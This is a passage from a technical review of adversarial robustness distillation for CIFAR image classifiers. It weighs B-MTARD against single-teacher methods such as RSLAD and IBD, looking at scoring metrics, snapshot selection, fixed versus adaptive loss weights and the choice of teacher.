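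But a sceptic who says "artificially" is assuming what they have to show. B-MTARD really does classify 421 more photographs correctly. The harmonic mean can also rank models oddly. A program that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image is right on 10% of them, with or without an attack, so its harmonic mean is 10. That puts it above the network with 94.57% clean accuracy, a ranking almost nobody would accept.

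The July 2026 table also wrongly lists RSLAD's AutoAttack harmonic mean on CIFAR-10 as 62.91, the same as for ARD in the row above. RSLAD's own accuracies give 63.67. With the correct figure, the paper's best method, a two-teacher scheme called Joint Distillation, leads RSLAD by 0.49 points rather than 1.25.

### Which mix of inputs would justify a score

A weighted average does have a natural meaning. If a fraction q of the images reaching a classifier are attacked ones, and every attack is as strong as AutoAttack, then the expected share of correct answers is

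$$(1-q)\,c + q\,r$$

W-Robust accuracy with equal weights gives the expected accuracy of a system where half of all inputs are attacks. On the CIFAR-10 figures, the normally trained network gives the most correct answers when attacks make up less than about 12% of inputs, RSLAD when they make up more than about 54%, and B-MTARD in between. So a user who expects a fifth of inputs to be attacks has reason to choose B-MTARD, even if the method doesn't improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

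The errors may also differ in cost. Take a system where 10% of inputs are attacks, and a mistake on an attacked image costs k times as much as one on a clean image. B-MTARD has a lower expected cost than RSLAD when

$$0.9 \times 4.21 > 0.1 \times k \times 3.54$$

B-MTARD is the better choice when the cost ratio k is below about 10.7, and RSLAD is better above that. Few papers in this area describe an application that could determine k, so weighting clean and robust accuracy equally is mostly a convention.

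The harmonic mean is harder to justify in this way. It doesn't correspond to any fixed mix of inputs, because the weight it gives a point of robust accuracy changes with the model being scored. It can be used as a rough check for lopsided models, but a lower harmonic mean doesn't establish that B-MTARD is the worse choice.

### Choosing the snapshot by the reported score

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by W-Robust accuracy, the same score used to pick each method's snapshot. This treats the methods alike, but it has two side effects.

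One is that selection can inflate the score. If the selection uses the test images, as Zi and colleagues' did for their normally trained network, part of the winning snapshot's score is luck. Suppose the scores of ten late snapshots vary independently around the same level with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the ten will average about 0.3 points above that level, nearly as much as B-MTARD's whole lead over RSLAD. Since every method gets this bonus, most of it should cancel in a comparison, unless one method's scores fluctuate more than another's.

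The other side effect is a shift along the trade-off. Zi and colleagues' MobileNetV2, trained with ARD on CIFAR-100, is a clear example:

| Snapshot of the same training run | Clean | AA | W-Robust | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust under PGD | 59.83 | 25.53 | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| Last | 61.66 | 24.34 | 43.0 | 34.9 |

Nobody added a teacher or changed a loss weight between these snapshots, but clean accuracy still rose by 1.83 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.19. Selecting by W-Robust accuracy would keep the last snapshot, while selecting by harmonic mean would keep the earlier one. The two scores rank these snapshots in opposite orders, just as they do B-MTARD and RSLAD.

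But selection can't account for the whole difference between the methods. B-MTARD's MobileNet-v2 student on CIFAR-100 has 4.47 points more clean accuracy than this last ARD snapshot and only 0.33 points less AA accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the choice of RSLAD snapshot as the baseline also matters little. B-MTARD's break-even weight is again 0.46 against the snapshot that Zi and colleagues kept.

The attack used during selection may matter more. AutoAttack is slow, so researchers usually choose snapshots with a faster attack. A later snapshot might gain 1.0 point of clean accuracy but lose 0.8 under PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack. Researchers selecting with PGD would keep that snapshot, although AutoAttack would have led them to reject it. Two-teacher students lose more accuracy than the others when the test changes from PGD to AutoAttack, so their results may depend more on which attack is used for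 selection.

The harmonic means above are a little unfair to B-MTARD for a related reason. Zhao and colleagues picked the snapshots for W-Robust accuracy, and an earlier or later one might have had a higher harmonic mean. The two ARD snapshots differ by 0.9 points of harmonic mean, while B-MTARD trails the best single-teacher student by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Selecting every student by harmonic mean would probably narrow the gap, but the single-teacher students would benefit too.

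### The random-choice floor

Some pairs of clean and robust accuracy are available without any new training. A system could hold both the normally trained network and the RSLAD student, and toss a biased coin for each image to decide which of them answers. To match B-MTARD's 88.20% clean accuracy, the normally trained network has to answer with probability

$$p = \frac{88.20 - 83.99}{94.57 - 83.99} = 0.398$$

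An attacker who can't see the coin has to settle on one altered image in advance. In the worst case the alteration fools the normally trained network every time, as well as the RSLAD student whenever it can. The system then still gives the right answer on at least

$$(1-p) \times 50.98\% = 30.7\%$$

of the test images on average. This guarantee is only as good as AutoAttack's estimate of RSLAD's robustness. The true figure might be higher, because one alteration may not fool both networks at once.

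B-MTARD scores 47.44%, almost 17 points above this floor, so it does much better than a crude mixture of an accurate model and a robust one. MTARD's 46.18% is also above its own floor of 34.7%.

It is easy to do better than choosing at random between RSLAD and the normally trained network, though. Random choice loses 4.8 points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained, while B-MTARD loses 0.84. Random choice loses more because it gives up the same share of robustness on every image, including those that RSLAD could keep robust without losing clean accuracy, whereas a trained network can adapt its decisions to individual images.

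Methods without a second teacher also do better than the coin toss. Zi and colleagues trained a student with no teacher by replacing the robust soft labels in RSLAD with smoothed true labels, which move a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to the others. The student reached 85.67% clean and 47.88% AA accuracy. At that clean accuracy, a coin toss between their normally trained network and their RSLAD student would guarantee 41.0% AA accuracy. Cui and colleagues changed only the penalty weight in TRADES, and their WideResNet lost about 1.2 robust points for each clean point it gained, also far fewer than the coin toss would lose.

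Zi and colleagues' RSLAD student with a normally trained teacher falls 1.1 points below the floor, since the coin would guarantee 44.0% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. Falling below the floor is a good reason to reject a method, but a method above it has only been shown to beat a mixture of two existing models. The frontier of single-teacher students may lie far above that mixture.

### Two points and an unknown curve

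The sceptical case is also incomplete, because B-MTARD and RSLAD could lie on different frontiers even though each is better on one of the two accuracies. The published pairs don't show whether RSLAD's robust accuracy would be above or below B-MTARD's 47.44% if more weight on its clean loss brought it to B-MTARD's clean accuracy of 88.20%. Only a sweep of RSLAD's own weight could settle this.

Zi and colleagues' ablation gives a little evidence that a single teacher can produce a similar trade-off. They trained a ResNet-18 with ARD's training loss and RSLAD's attack, using the same single robust teacher, and it reached 84.70% clean and 50.35% AA accuracy. Compared with their standard RSLAD student, it gained 1.32 clean points and lost 1.14 robust points. It therefore lost 0.86 robust points per clean point gained, almost exactly the same rate as B-MTARD. If that rate stayed constant up to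 88.20% clean accuracy, a single-teacher student would have about 47.3% AA accuracy, within 0.2 points of B-MTARD.

The robust accuracy lost per point of clean accuracy gained probably wouldn't stay constant, because the easiest gains in clean accuracy tend to come first. The estimate also extrapolates from a difference of 1.32 points, measured on one pair of training runs, to one of 4.82 points. A true figure of 45% would not be surprising. The clue makes the sceptical reading plausible near RSLAD's usual setting, where a single teacher can evidently trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy at the same rate. B-MTARD is most likely to have moved the frontier at clean accuracies of 87% or more, which none of the single-teacher students in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison reaches.

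## Whether the balancing rules do more than set a weight

Even if a second teacher helps at high clean accuracy, B-MTARD's rules for balancing the loss weights and temperatures may not be the reason. Trying enough fixed weights and temperatures might produce an equally good student. In that case, the rules would save tuning but wouldn't achieve a combination of clean and robust accuracy that fixed settings can't.

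### What a weighted sum can reach

If training finds the student with the lowest weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, and both weights are fixed and positive, then no other student can improve on one loss without doing worse on the other, because its sum would be lower. Every such weighting therefore leads to a point on the frontier of the two losses. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also state a partial converse. If both losses are convex functions of the network's parameters, every point on the frontier can be reached with some fixed weighting, so no adaptive rule can beat a well-chosen fixed weight.

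The losses of deep networks aren't convex, and fixed weights can then miss parts of the frontier. Three invented students show how.

| Invented student | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Average of the losses | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.04 |

None of the three dominates another. With equal weights, A and C both beat B. Putting more weight on the clean loss lowers A's weighted loss further, and putting more on the adversarial loss does the same for C, while B's stays at 0.65, so no fixed weighting selects B.

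In theory, MTARD's loss rule can do more than set a weight, because it could select B. With β = 1 and no smoothing, the rule lowers the sum of the squared losses, each divided by that loss's initial value. If both losses start at the same value, B has the lowest sum.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, showed that such gaps occur even in linear networks that predict several quantities through a shared layer too narrow to serve them all. In one experiment, a network with a single shared unit predicted three torques of a robot arm. They fitted 100,000 models with random fixed task weights, and nearly all did well on only one or two of the three tasks. Two adaptive optimisers found balanced solutions that the fixed weights had missed.

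Hu and colleagues proved that, for a shared layer with one unit, fixed weights reach the whole frontier if flipping the signs of some tasks' best linear predictions can remove every negative correlation between them. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough, so fixed weights always reach the whole frontier in this setting. The theorem doesn't cover MTARD, whose networks are nonlinear, but MTARD has only two losses, and the failure that Hu and colleagues demonstrated needs a third task.

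Changing a temperature has a different effect from changing a weight. On a clean image, the gradient of the weighted KL loss with respect to the student's logits is

$$w_{\mathrm{nat}}\left(S(x) - T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)\right)$$

Changing the weight only scales this gradient, while changing the temperature changes the label T_nat(x) and therefore the output at which the gradient vanishes. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 85% to "cat" for a photograph of a cat. A label of 99% pushes that probability up at any positive weight, while a label softened to 77% pushes it down. Softer labels can therefore lead to students that no choice of loss weight would produce.

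But a fixed temperature can soften labels too. In Zhao and colleagues' plot of the first 40 of 300 epochs, the gap between the two teachers' entropies closed quickly and then stayed small. For most of training, a well-chosen constant temperature might have had nearly the same effect.

### What each rule added on CIFAR-10

Zhao and colleagues tested the balancing rules by adding them to a baseline that trained a ResNet-18 student with two teachers, loss weights fixed at 0.5 each and both temperatures set to 1. They report the changes in W-Robust accuracy under PGD-sat (PGD with a step size of 2/255), PGD-trades (PGD with a step size of 0.003) and CW. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other three.

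| Rule added | PGD-sat | PGD-trades | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss balancing, to the baseline | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Loss balancing, with entropy balancing already present | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Entropy balancing, with loss balancing already present | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Entropy balancing, to the baseline | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.39 |

The 0.94-point figure under CW comes from the paper's text, while its main results give 1.07. With either figure, entropy balancing alone provides more than four fifths of the combined gain, and loss balancing adds at most a third of a point.

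The gain from entropy balancing also holds under AutoAttack, where B-MTARD's W-Robust accuracy is 1.05 points above MTARD's. B-MTARD dominates MTARD on clean and robust accuracy in four of the six pairings of student and dataset, and in the other two it gains far more robust accuracy than it loses in clean accuracy, so the gain doesn't look like just a shift along the trade-off. These results are the best evidence that one of the rules does something a loss weight can't, although the comparison covers only one setting of MTARD.

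The evidence for loss balancing is much weaker, because 0.5/0.5 is the only fixed weighting in the ablation. If weights of 0.4 and 0.6 suited these teachers better, a rule that moved towards them would beat the baseline, but so would fixing the weights at those values from the start. Zhao and colleagues also show that the rule brings the two relative losses closer together, but a different fixed weighting could do that too, by putting more emphasis on whichever loss had fallen less.

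### The sweeps of β and temperature

Zhao and colleagues also varied β, which controls how strongly the loss rule reacts to an imbalance, and both teachers' initial temperature. They compared the settings by W-Robust accuracy, but the separate clean and robust accuracies are more informative. The standard setting is β = 1 with an initial temperature of 1, and every other row changes one of these values.

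| Setting | Clean | PGD-sat | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.20 | 51.68 | 49.88 |
| Initial temperature 2 | 88.22 | 51.43 | 49.79 |
| Initial temperature 5 | 89.27 | 47.89 | 43.99 |
| Initial temperature 8 | 88.64 | 46.97 | 42.45 |
| β = 0.5 | 88.51 | 50.24 | 48.59 |
| β = 4 | 89.10 | 50.01 | 48.61 |
| β = 10 | 88.63 | 49.09 | 48.16 |

None of the other settings dominates the standard one. Raising β to 4 gains 0.90 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.27 points of robust accuracy under CW. An initial temperature of 5 gains only slightly more clean accuracy, 1.07 points, and loses 5.89 robust points. The setting β = 4 dominates both β = 10 and an initial temperature of 8. It also dominates β = 0.5 under CW, but only by two test images, and not under PGD. An initial temperature of 2 gives almost the same student as 1.

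The ablation adds one more point to the β sweep. At β = 0 the loss rule always aims for equal weights, so the baseline with entropy balancing is in effect the β = 0 setting. Subtracting the ablation's gains from B-MTARD's scores gives this setting's W-Robust accuracy.

| β | PGD-sat | PGD-trades | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed equal weights) | 69.61 | 71.07 | 68.89 |
| 0.5 | 69.38 | 70.97 | 68.55 |
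| 1 | 69.94 | 71.30 | 69.04 |
| 4 | 69.56 | 71.07 | 68.86 |
| 10 | 68.86 | 70.63 | 68.40 |

Fixed equal weights match or beat the adaptive rule at every value of β except 1, which Zhao and colleagues chose because it scored best. Scores fall from β = 0 to 0.5, rise at 1 and fall again at 4. This pattern could come from a real effect or from small random differences between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would help tell which. These results give little reason to believe that adapting the loss weights helps once entropy balancing is present.

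The entropy rule adjusts how the softening is split between the two teachers, but the initial temperature largely determines the total amount. Each update moves the two temperatures equally far in opposite directions, so their sum stays constant until one of them reaches a limit. If both start at 5, for example, their average stays at 5 until then. In the temperature sweep, accuracy under CW falls by more than seven points between initial temperatures of 1 and 8. Zhao and colleagues picked 1 after seeing these results but used 2 for MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-10, so B-MTARD still needs some tuning by hand. They didn't test constant, unequal temperatures, such as 2 for the clean teacher and 1 for the robust one.

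Results for the student trained on averaged teacher logits also suggest that the labels matter more than the weights. This student has no balancing rule, yet its W-Robust accuracy trails B-MTARD's by only 0.73 points under AutoAttack, compared with 2.25 under FGSM. It trails MTARD under FGSM and both versions of PGD, but beats MTARD by 0.15 points under CW and 0.32 under AutoAttack.

Averaging logits changes the labels. With two classes, if the teachers gave "cat" probabilities of 99% and 80%, an equal average of their logits would give it about 95%. A fixed change to the labels therefore did at least as well as MTARD's adaptive weights under the two strongest attacks.

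### Adaptive and fixed weights in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one network for several tasks at once, have compared adaptive weights with fixed ones more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues, who introduced GradNorm, the source of MTARD's loss rule, ran a control that B-MTARD lacks. They averaged each task's weight over a training run, then trained a new network with the weights fixed at those averages. They compared the two versions on three tasks for each of three combinations of network and indoor-scene dataset. The adaptive version had lower error in five of the nine comparisons, and the fixed version in four.

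Changing the weights during training helped one of the networks, giving a depth error of 0.663, compared with 0.695 for the fixed averages and 0.697 for equal weights. For the other network, the fixed averages gave most of the improvement over equal weights. On the larger dataset, its error in locating room corners was 8.39 with equal weights, 7.69 with the fixed averages and 7.73 with weights that changed during training.

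Chen and colleagues also trained 100 networks with random fixed loss weights, for 15,000 steps instead of the usual 80,000. None matched GradNorm at that stage, and networks did worse the further their weights were from GradNorm's averages. This suggests that GradNorm helped mainly by finding good weights in a single run.

Xin and colleagues tested that idea on small models that translate from English into two languages. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 models, one for every combination of nine fixed task weightings and six learning rates. They then trained GradNorm and several other adaptive methods with the same batch size and number of steps. For French with Chinese and French with German, the results of every adaptive method fell on the trade-off curve formed by the fixed weightings. In most runs the adaptive weights barely changed.

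For French paired with Romanian, which had far less training data, a fixed weighting of about 0.3 to 0.7 gave better results on both languages than any adaptive method. Fixed weights also did better on a street-scene dataset, where one task's loss was about ten times the other's.

They also found that coarse tuning is a likely source of false gains. When they simulated researchers who try only three widely spaced learning rates, the best result varied six to seven times as much as it did between random seeds. An adaptive method can therefore appear to win because its authors tuned the baseline too coarsely, and repeating both runs with new seeds won't reveal the problem.

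Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argued that equal weights are usually enough. With ordinary regularisation, such as dropout and weight decay, equal weights matched five kinds of adaptive optimiser on three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks. Their analysis suggests that the adaptive methods helped partly by reducing overfitting. They did not test GradNorm. For methods that only reweight the losses, they cite the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), which they say found tuned fixed weights competitive.

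The two 2022 papers disagree about how much the choice of weight matters. On the street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient even though the losses differ in scale, while Xin and colleagues got most of their best results with less than a fifth of the weight on the larger loss. Both conclusions count against MTARD's adaptive rule, because either equal weights are enough or a sweep will find better ones.

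Hu and colleagues, writing partly in reply, accept the experiments but point out that the theory Xin and colleagues cite assumes convex losses, so it can't explain why fixed weights do so well in deep networks. Without an explanation, it is unclear whether the result carries over to adversarial training, which none of these studies tested. In most of them, each task also had its own output layers, while MTARD's two losses share all of the student's parameters and push the student toward different outputs on nearly identical images.

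### A sweep that would settle it

The smallest useful experiment would copy Chen and colleagues' control. It would record B-MTARD's weights and temperatures, average each over the run, excluding the first few epochs, and train new students with those values fixed. If the new students matched B-MTARD, changing the settings during training would have no benefit of its own. The differences to be measured are small, so the experiment needs repeated runs. If W-Robust accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a 0.3-point difference would be twice its standard error with about eight runs per method.

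A full sweep could combine nine fixed loss weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, with six fixed temperatures for the clean teacher, from 1 to 4, while keeping the robust teacher's temperature at 1. That makes 54 students, as many as Xin and colleagues trained for each language pair. B-MTARD should get a comparable budget for tuning β and the initial temperature, and the learning rate should be tuned equally finely for both methods. Snapshots should be selected using held-out training images, and the final plot should show clean accuracy against AA accuracy.

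The students trained with both temperatures at 1 would trace the curve to compare with MTARD. If MTARD lay on that curve, its loss rule would only be choosing a weight. If softening the clean teacher's labels moved the whole curve outward and B-MTARD lay on the new curve, the improvement would come from the softer labels, and a fixed temperature could produce it. The adaptive rules would be doing more than tuning only if B-MTARD repeatedly landed beyond every curve that the fixed settings traced.

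## What happens when only the clean teacher is added

A smaller experiment can also help isolate the clean teacher's contribution by adding a clean teacher to a good single-teacher method and changing as little else as possible. Takahashi and colleagues did roughly this in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (July 2026). On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher raised the student's clean accuracy by about 0.8 points and usually lowered its robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point. A different loss weight, training setup or robust teacher can change the results by as much or more.

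### The losses, from one teacher to two

The single-teacher method is information bottleneck distillation (IBD), from Kuang, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2023). An information bottleneck is a network whose internal features Z keep as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about the image X:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

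I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A network that discards most details of the image should be less sensitive to small changes in it. Mutual information is hard to compute in a deep network, so Kuang and colleagues had the student copy a robust teacher's soft labels in place of the first term and the teacher's internal features in place of the second.

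The two networks have different layers, so IBD needs a way to decide which ones to compare. It averages each layer's features into a short vector, then uses learned linear maps to turn the teacher's vectors into queries Q and the student's into keys K. The attention matrix comes from comparing every query with every key:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top W K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

W is another learned matrix and d is the length of a query. The entry A_ij sets how strongly layer i of the teacher guides layer j of the student, and the entries for each teacher layer sum to 1. With F for a layer's features, resized and averaged over channels so that they can be compared, the feature loss for a teacher T is

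$$D_T(x) = \sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}\left(F^T_i(x) - F^S_j(x)\right)^2$$

IBD adds this to a clean and an adversarial loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{IBD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)) + \beta D_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')$$

Takahashi and colleagues kept the original weights, α = 0.9 and β = 0.8. Their first method, Double Distillation (DD), takes the labels for clean images from a clean teacher:

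$$L_{\mathrm{DD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')) + \beta D_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')$$

Joint Distillation (JD) keeps DD's first two terms but also makes the student match the clean teacher's features on clean images, with a separate attention matrix. Its feature loss is

$$\beta\left[(1-\alpha)D_{\mathrm{nat}}(x) + \alpha D_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')\right]$$

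Cross-entropy with a soft label differs from KL divergence only by the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student. DD's first two terms are therefore equivalent to MTARD's two losses with fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The clean teacher has much less influence in DD than in MTARD with equal weights, and the feature loss also ties the student to the robust teacher.

DD also changes the target for attacked images. Kuang and colleagues' version of IBD uses the robust teacher's output on the original image, while DD uses that teacher's output on the attacked image. The paper doesn't test this change without the clean teacher, so part of the difference between IBD's and DD's results may come from the new target instead.

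### The gain in matched training setups

The student was a PreActResNet-18, and both CIFAR-10 teachers were WideResNet-34-10 networks. Takahashi and colleagues used two training setups. "Global regularisation" penalises large values in all trained parameters and uses a 10-step PGD attack. "Selective regularisation" exempts the student's bias terms and the attention module from the penalty. That change alone led to overfitting, so they combined it with a 20-step attack.

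| CIFAR-10 setup | IBD clean | IBD AA | DD clean | DD AA | JD clean | JD AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 83.25 | 51.81 | 84.08 | 51.69 | 84.02 | 51.89 |
| Global, no attention module | 83.25 | 51.93 | 84.38 | 51.22 | 84.04 | 51.36 |
| Selective | 83.62 | 51.78 | 84.37 | 51.40 | 84.38 | 51.39 |

On average, the two-teacher students gain 0.84 points of clean accuracy over IBD and lose 0.35 points of AA accuracy. They lose about 0.4 robust points for each clean point gained, half the rate in B-MTARD's original CIFAR-10 comparison with RSLAD. In the global setup, JD beats IBD on both measures, but it correctly classifies only 77 more clean test images and 8 more attacked ones.

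The CIFAR-100 results are similar. IBD reached 58.28% clean and 29.04% AA accuracy. DD gained 0.81 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.78 points of AA accuracy, while JD gained 1.17 and lost 0.25. Across both datasets, the clean teacher raised clean accuracy in all eight comparisons and lowered AA accuracy in seven. This is fairly convincing evidence that adding the clean teacher raises clean accuracy, even though the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars.

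The size of the change is less certain. A second table in the paper lists DD's clean accuracy in the selective setup as 84.06%, not 84.37%. The harmonic mean beside it, 64.09, implies an AA accuracy of 51.79%, not 51.40%. The other harmonic means in that row also fit the lower clean accuracy, so the row may come from a second training run. If so, DD's results vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. Only the second pair of figures dominates IBD's in the same setup.

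The way IBD was reproduced may affect the comparison just as much. Kuang and colleagues reported 83.17% clean and 52.11% AA accuracy for their own PreActResNet-18, and that AA accuracy is 0.3 points higher than the IBD student's in the global setup. Their figures give a harmonic mean of 64.07, compared with 64.02 for DD and 64.16 for JD.

The attention module's contribution is also unclear. Under global regularisation, its weights become equal within about a dozen epochs, probably because the penalty shrinks the learned maps until every query-key pair has nearly the same score. Yet removing the module lowered AA accuracy by about half a point for both DD and JD. Takahashi and colleagues write that clean accuracy also fell, but their table shows slight increases. Under selective regularisation, the module concentrates on a few pairs of layers. Training adjusts the attention weights to reduce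 the feature loss, which the module could do simply by favouring pairs that already match.

### Changing the loss weight

The paper also tests each method at three values of α, the weight on the adversarial loss. A lower α puts more weight on clean images.

| Method | α | Clean | AA | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.85 | 83.65 | 52.07 | 64.19 |
| IBD | 0.90 | 83.62 | 51.78 | 63.96 |
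| IBD | 0.95 | 83.19 | 51.76 | 63.81 |
| DD | 0.85 | 84.32 | 51.05 | 63.60 |
| DD | 0.90 | 84.08 | 51.69 | 64.02 |
| DD | 0.95 | 83.69 | 51.45 | 63.72 |
| JD | 0.85 | 84.34 | 51.73 | 64.13 |
| JD | 0.90 | 84.02 | 51.89 | 64.16 |
| JD | 0.95 | 83.48 | 51.63 | 63.79 |

Takahashi and colleagues present JD as the method with the best balance, but their main comparison includes the baseline, IBD, only at a loss weight of α = 0.9. With α slightly lower, at 0.85, IBD has the highest AA accuracy of all nine students and ties JD's best result for the highest harmonic mean, the paper's preferred score.

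JD keeps some advantage in clean accuracy. At α = 0.9, its clean accuracy is 0.37 points higher than the best IBD student's, and its AA accuracy is 0.18 points lower. None of the IBD students reaches 84% clean accuracy, but the sweep stops at α = 0.85, where IBD is still improving on both measures. An α of 0.7 or 0.8 might have reached 84%, and the robust accuracy there would have shown whether the clean teacher helped. The setups also differ: the IBD students in this sweep used selective regularisation, while the DD and JD students used global regularisation.

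The paper's appendix adds B-MTARD's balancing rules to both new methods. The next table also includes the paper's B-MTARD result.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AA | W-Robust (AA) | Harmonic mean (AA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 84.08 | 54.71 | 51.69 | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| DD with balancing | 85.12 | 54.40 | 50.37 | 67.7 | 63.3 |
| JD | 84.02 | 54.77 | 51.89 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| JD with balancing | 86.77 | 52.55 | 47.14 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
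| B-MTARD | 89.52 | 50.91 | 45.12 | 67.3 | 60.0 |

Balancing raised clean accuracy by 1.04 points for DD and 2.75 for JD, but lowered AA accuracy by 1.32 and 4.75. W-Robust accuracy and the harmonic mean also fell. This is probably because MTARD's weight rule targets equal weights when both losses have fallen by the same fraction, which would give the clean loss far more weight than DD's usual 0.1. The rules therefore seem to have traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy in these students, at a worse rate than B-MTARD did relative to RSLAD. This may not be an exact test of B-MTARD, because the appendix gives a different version of the temperature rule.

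The results also depend on the attack used for testing. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by about 3 points for DD and JD, 4.0 for balanced DD, 5.4 for balanced JD and 5.8 for B-MTARD. Under PGD, balancing even raises DD's harmonic mean slightly, from 66.29 to 66.38.

The B-MTARD figures probably come from a new training run, since neither the CIFAR-10 pair nor the CIFAR-100 pair matches any result in Zhao and colleagues' tables, and the student's architecture is slightly different. The paper doesn't name that student's teachers, so the gap of more than four points in harmonic mean between B-MTARD and JD can't be attributed to the method alone. RSLAD, which uses a single teacher, trails JD by only half a point once its misprinted score is corrected.

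### Larger students gain more

Takahashi and colleagues also varied the student's size, from 1 million to 21 million parameters. The robust teacher has 46 million parameters. The DD and JD columns show the difference from IBD at the same student size, in percentage points.

| Student parameters | IBD clean | IBD AA | DD clean | DD AA | JD clean | JD AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87 | 44.29 | −0.03 | +0.10 | +0.69 | −0.74 |
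| 5 million | 81.91 | 48.82 | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.16 | −0.71 |
| 11 million | 83.62 | 51.78 | +0.46 | −0.09 | +0.40 | +0.11 |
| 21 million | 83.93 | 53.52 | +1.04 | −0.04 | +1.15 | −0.16 |

With the largest student, DD classifies 104 more clean test images correctly and only 4 fewer attacked ones. With the smallest student, DD makes almost no difference, while JD gains clean accuracy but loses slightly more robustness. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that larger students can better use information from two very different teachers.

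Lee and Chung's 2026 study of robust overfitting makes this plausible. They trained 60 robust models of each architecture and counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images all 60 got wrong. The count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. If a small student already can't learn a sixth of the images robustly, it may have little capacity left for a second teacher's labels.

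The evidence for a size effect is weak. The gain from DD doesn't rise steadily with size, and each figure appears to come from a single run. IBD also again used selective regularisation, while DD and JD used global. At 11 million parameters, where the paper has results for both setups, DD's clean gain is 0.83 points when the regularisation matches and 0.46 when it doesn't. That 0.37-point difference is more than half of the apparent increase in DD's gain between 11 and 21 million parameters.

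If the effect is real, the MTARD papers tested their idea under unfavourable conditions, because their two main students were small. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and MobileNet-v2 has fewer.

### The robust teacher can matter more than the method

A larger teacher, unlike a larger student, doesn't reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues used larger teachers in B-MTARD, the student's W-Robust accuracy fell under both PGD and CW. Under CW, it fell from 69.04 to 68.48 with a larger clean teacher, and to 67.89 when the robust teacher was larger too.

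Size may not be the reason. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used six single-teacher methods, including ARD and RSLAD, to distill ResNet-18 students from 15 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Five of the teachers show the range.

| Robust teacher | Teacher clean | Teacher AA | RSLAD student AA | Best student AA, six methods |
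|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 44.75 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 44.26 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 | 49.56 | 51.53 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 85.21 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 53.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 45.33 | 49.69 |

The most robust teacher produced one of the weakest RSLAD students. The two WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same architecture, but their students differ by 8.5 points. The last two teachers differ by only 1.4 points in AA accuracy, but their students differ by 6.9. Changing the teacher moved the student's AA accuracy by 9.5 to 11.1 points, depending on the method, while changing the method moved it by 2.9 to 7.4 points, depending on the teacher.

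Lee and Chung found that the best predictor was how often an attack built against the student also disturbed the teacher. When such attacks rarely disturb the teacher, it gives confident labels even for attacked images, and the student tends to overfit. The stronger robust teacher in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may have been one of Lee and Chung's 15 teachers, since both papers used a WideResNet-70-16 from the same 2020 work. Its RSLAD student reached 48.89% AA accuracy, 3.3 points below the best student.

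The choice of snapshot probably exaggerates these gaps. Lee and Chung's ordinary adversarial training reached 40.85% AA accuracy. In Kuang and colleagues' tables, the same kind of training reached 41.58% at the last snapshot and 47.73% at the most robust one, so Lee and Chung's figures probably come from last snapshots, where overfitting reduces robustness most. Between its best and last snapshots, the weakest RSLAD student lost 7.0 points under PGD, while the strongest lost 0.15. Comparing best snapshots might shrink the 11-point gap between these two students to about 4 points, which is still ten times the average loss of robustness from adding the clean teacher to IBD.

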